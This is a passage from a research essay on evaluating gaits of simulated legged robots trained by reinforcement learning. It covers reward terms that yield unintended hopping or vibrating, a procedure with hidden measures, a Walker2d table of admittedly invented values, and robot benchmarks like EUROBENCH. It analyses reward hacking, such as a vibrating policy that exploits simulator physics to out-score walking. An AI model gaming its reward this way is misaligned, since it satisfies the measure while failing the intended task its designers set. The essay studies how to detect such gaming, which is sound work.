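Training on a gait measure can also produce a movement that satisfies only that measure. Kordos and colleagues' Go2 returned to bounding when they added footfall terms, and symmetry terms carry a similar risk. The example symmetry term in the LeggedGym-Ex guide compares the left and right joints at the same instant. It therefore penalizes a trot, in which the left and right legs are half a stride apart, but not a bound with matching legs. If each thigh and calf joint swings 0.3 radians either way twice a second, the trot's penalty at the guide's example weight is about 0.12, compared with a maximum reward of 1 for following the speed command.

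In *Echo in the Steps*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a better symmetry term for a humanoid that crosses gaps and narrow beams. The term requires the policy to respond to a mirrored situation with mirrored actions. Alternating steps can satisfy it, but so can jumping with both feet together, and the researchers report that the term alone can lead to synchronized hopping. They added a penalty for moving both legs the same way at once. The robot completed 96.7 percent of trials with both terms and 85.0 percent with neither, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects. A walker could still satisfy both terms by vibrating its legs alternately.

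Robots with more legs have the same problem. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reward that led four-legged robots to trot made their six-legged robot pronk. They split its feet into two groups of three and added a reward for having exactly one group on the ground. A robot could earn this reward by hopping on the same three legs, so they needed another term to make it use both groups equally.

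In other cases the problem was the balance between reward terms. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes training a robot modeled on TARS, from the film *Interstellar*, to roll. The robot learned a twisting, frog-like hop when the reward for heading toward the goal dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for angular velocity did. It rolled only after the researchers locked some of its joints to form a wheel. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) describes a robot that stamped its feet rapidly before jumping, until the researchers rewarded early foot contact and penalized frequent changes of contact.

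These are mostly brief remarks by engineers, without counts of how often each gait appeared, but they describe the same pattern, in which an engineer sees an unwanted gait and adds a term to remove it. The quantity in that term is then no longer independent evidence.

A trained quantity can improve without producing the skill. In Bora's leg-lifting task, seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration each moved the quantity they targeted, but the robot never stood on one leg. The target pose put the robot's center of mass 21 centimeters to the side of the supporting foot, so it could not have balanced in that pose under any reward.

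### A procedure

A study could avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Write down the intended behavior before training, including which movements don't count.
2. Choose measures that are absent from the reward, and check whether they closely follow something in it.
3. Set their ranges from animals, people, physical robots or the laws of physics, at comparable speeds.
4. Test the ranges on gaits of known status.
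5. Keep some measures hidden until the policies are final.
6. Report every measure for every training run.

The first step requires more detail than the benchmark's documentation provides. *PROF* (2025), a method in which a language model writes reward code, gives the model the benchmark's task text. But neither a language model nor a person could tell from Hopper's text whether a series of tiny hops is acceptable. A useful statement of intended behavior would specify that, along with how much speed the designer would give up for a preferred gait.

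Joints that the reward does not cover are also worth measuring in the second step. At one stage Bora removed the penalty on the humanoid's waist, and the waist then stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. The twisted policy earned a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 versus 25.7) and fell less often, so reward and falls alone would have favored it.

A range from outside data may also be impossible for the simulated body to meet. Bora required a foot to be in the air for 50 percent of its swing, but the reference motion kept it there for only about 30 percent at the amplitude in use. Playing back a hand-built gait before training can reveal such mistakes with little effort.

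The gaits of known status should include failures, because sound gaits alone can't show whether a criterion rejects bad ones. For Walker2d, a researcher could deliberately train a two-footed hop, a one-legged hop, a vibration and an alternating run, all at 3 m/s. The set also needs enough examples, because a criterion that accepts 20 sound gaits out of 20 could still wrongly reject up to 14 percent of such gaits, at 95 percent confidence.

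A hidden measure guards against selecting a method that passed the other tests by luck. Suppose a bad gait has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If a researcher tries 20 versions of a method, all of them produce bad gaits, and their chances of passing are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. A colleague could hold back a measure and calculate it once, after the policies are final. If the researcher then changes the method in response, that measure is no longer hidden and the next version needs a new one.

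Reporting every run matters because an average can describe a gait that no policy uses. If four walkers alternate their feet (relative phase 0.5) and six hop with both feet together (relative phase 0), the mean is 0.2, which matches none of the ten. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* sets a good example by reporting its hopper's distance, torque, orientation and constraint violations separately, but these measures overlap with its reward, so they are not independent evidence.

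Tests can mislead in ways that more data won't fix. Bora's measure of foot height read 61 to 69 percent of its target during training, but the random noise added for exploration was tipping the foot. Without the noise, the policy never lifted the foot. In a push test, all the robots started together, so the push hit them at the same point in their stride. When pushed from one side, 88 percent fell at 0.5 m/s but only 50 percent at 2.0 m/s. When Bora randomized the timing, falls increased steadily with the size of the push. A gait study should therefore take its measurements with exploration noise off and vary the timing of its pushes.

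### The four Walker2d policies again

Suppose a researcher writes, before training, that the walker should travel forward for the whole episode, at any speed, by stepping with each of its two feet in turn, and that sliding doesn't count as stepping. The table applies this description to the four invented policies used to test Singha's cutoff. Their speeds and times follow from how they were defined, and the values in the last three rows are made up for illustration.

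| Measure | Accepted range and its source | Lurches and falls | Stands still | Walks | Vibrates and skids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time without a fall | 8 s (purpose) | 0.6 s | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Distance | at least 4 m (purpose) | 0.3 m | 0 m | 8 m | 24 m |
| Share of foot contact spent sliding | at most 10% (purpose) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 80% |
| Strides per second | at most 6 (trotting rats) | no full stride | no stride | 0.9 | 12 |
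| Phase between the feet | 0.4 to 0.6 (people, with a chosen margin) | no full stride | no stride | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the walk passes. Singha's cutoff, by contrast, classified the walk as exploiting and the falling policy as intended. A clean run at 3 m/s would also pass here.

Reward hacking requires a good score as well as failure at the written purpose, so once a gait has failed, the return becomes useful again for comparing it with the walk. The vibrating policy earns about twice as much as the walk, so the reward favors the wrong behavior. The falling and standing policies earn less than the walk, which suggests that they failed to learn. Some would dispute this for the standing policy, because it collects the healthy reward for doing nothing. Standing would count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the walk were the base policy and distance were the true reward.

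The vibrating policy could also stay in dispute. The researcher might have reserved a shorter time step as the hidden test. If the policy's speed falls from 3 m/s to 0.5 m/s, and random pushes of similar size don't have the same effect, it was probably exploiting the simulator, and people can object to that without consulting the written purpose. If it keeps its speed, the objection to it depends on the rule about sliding. It would then be the best of the four under Lillicrap and colleagues' task description, in which the walker had to move forward as quickly as possible without falling or pitching its torso too far.

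### Benchmarks for physical robots

Roboticists have already built shared tests for walking machines. Torricelli, Gonzalez-Vargas and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking Bipedal Locomotion*, proposed one scheme for humanoids, wearable robots such as exoskeletons, and people. *Benchmarking Lower Limb Wearable Robots* (2017) reproduces the scheme's protocol form, where an experimenter fills in the skill, the ground, the type of disturbance and the variables to record. The experimenter then increases the disturbance until the robot or person falls.

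The form lists stability and efficiency under "performance", separately from "human likeness", which covers joint movement and the forces behind it. This separation would help with the flailing humanoid, which could score well on performance and badly on human likeness. The experimenter would then have to say which one the study was about.

The European project EUROBENCH put such ideas into practice. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, it aimed to create the first benchmarking framework for robotic systems in Europe, with a focus on two-legged machines. Exoskeleton Report says the project produced a test facility for wearable robots in Spain, another for humanoids in Italy, and software with common protocols, scoring tools and a shared database.

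*Making Bipedal Robot Experiments Reproducible and Comparable* (Remazeilles, Dominguez and colleagues, 2022) describes the software. The project collected about 30 protocols. Each scoring program automatically calculates its indicators from a single run's data. Developers supply sample data with the expected results, so an automatic test can detect when a code change alters a score. Files are labeled by subject, condition and run, and a simulation study could use these labels for the training seed, physics settings and episode.

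The scheme would need several additions to work for simulated bodies. The sample data can be used to check that a program still calculates the same number, but not that the number separates good gaits from bad ones, so a study would also need a library of gaits already known to be good or bad. It would have to decide how to combine scores across runs and subjects, which Remazeilles and colleagues leave open. Some of their indicators are also lists or matrices, with no obvious way to rank one result above another. For one-legged and two-dimensional bodies, the study would need to give separate ranges or state that none exist.

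Physics is the largest gap. A EUROBENCH open call to teams in a humanoid robot soccer league states that "Simulation data is outside the scope of the project." A physical robot can't gain energy from a numerical error, so its benchmark doesn't need to check for one. A benchmark for MuJoCo would have to record contacts and forces at every physics step to catch such errors. It would also have to keep some of its scoring programs private, because a simulated walker can be trained against a public score for millions of steps, which turns the score into another reward.
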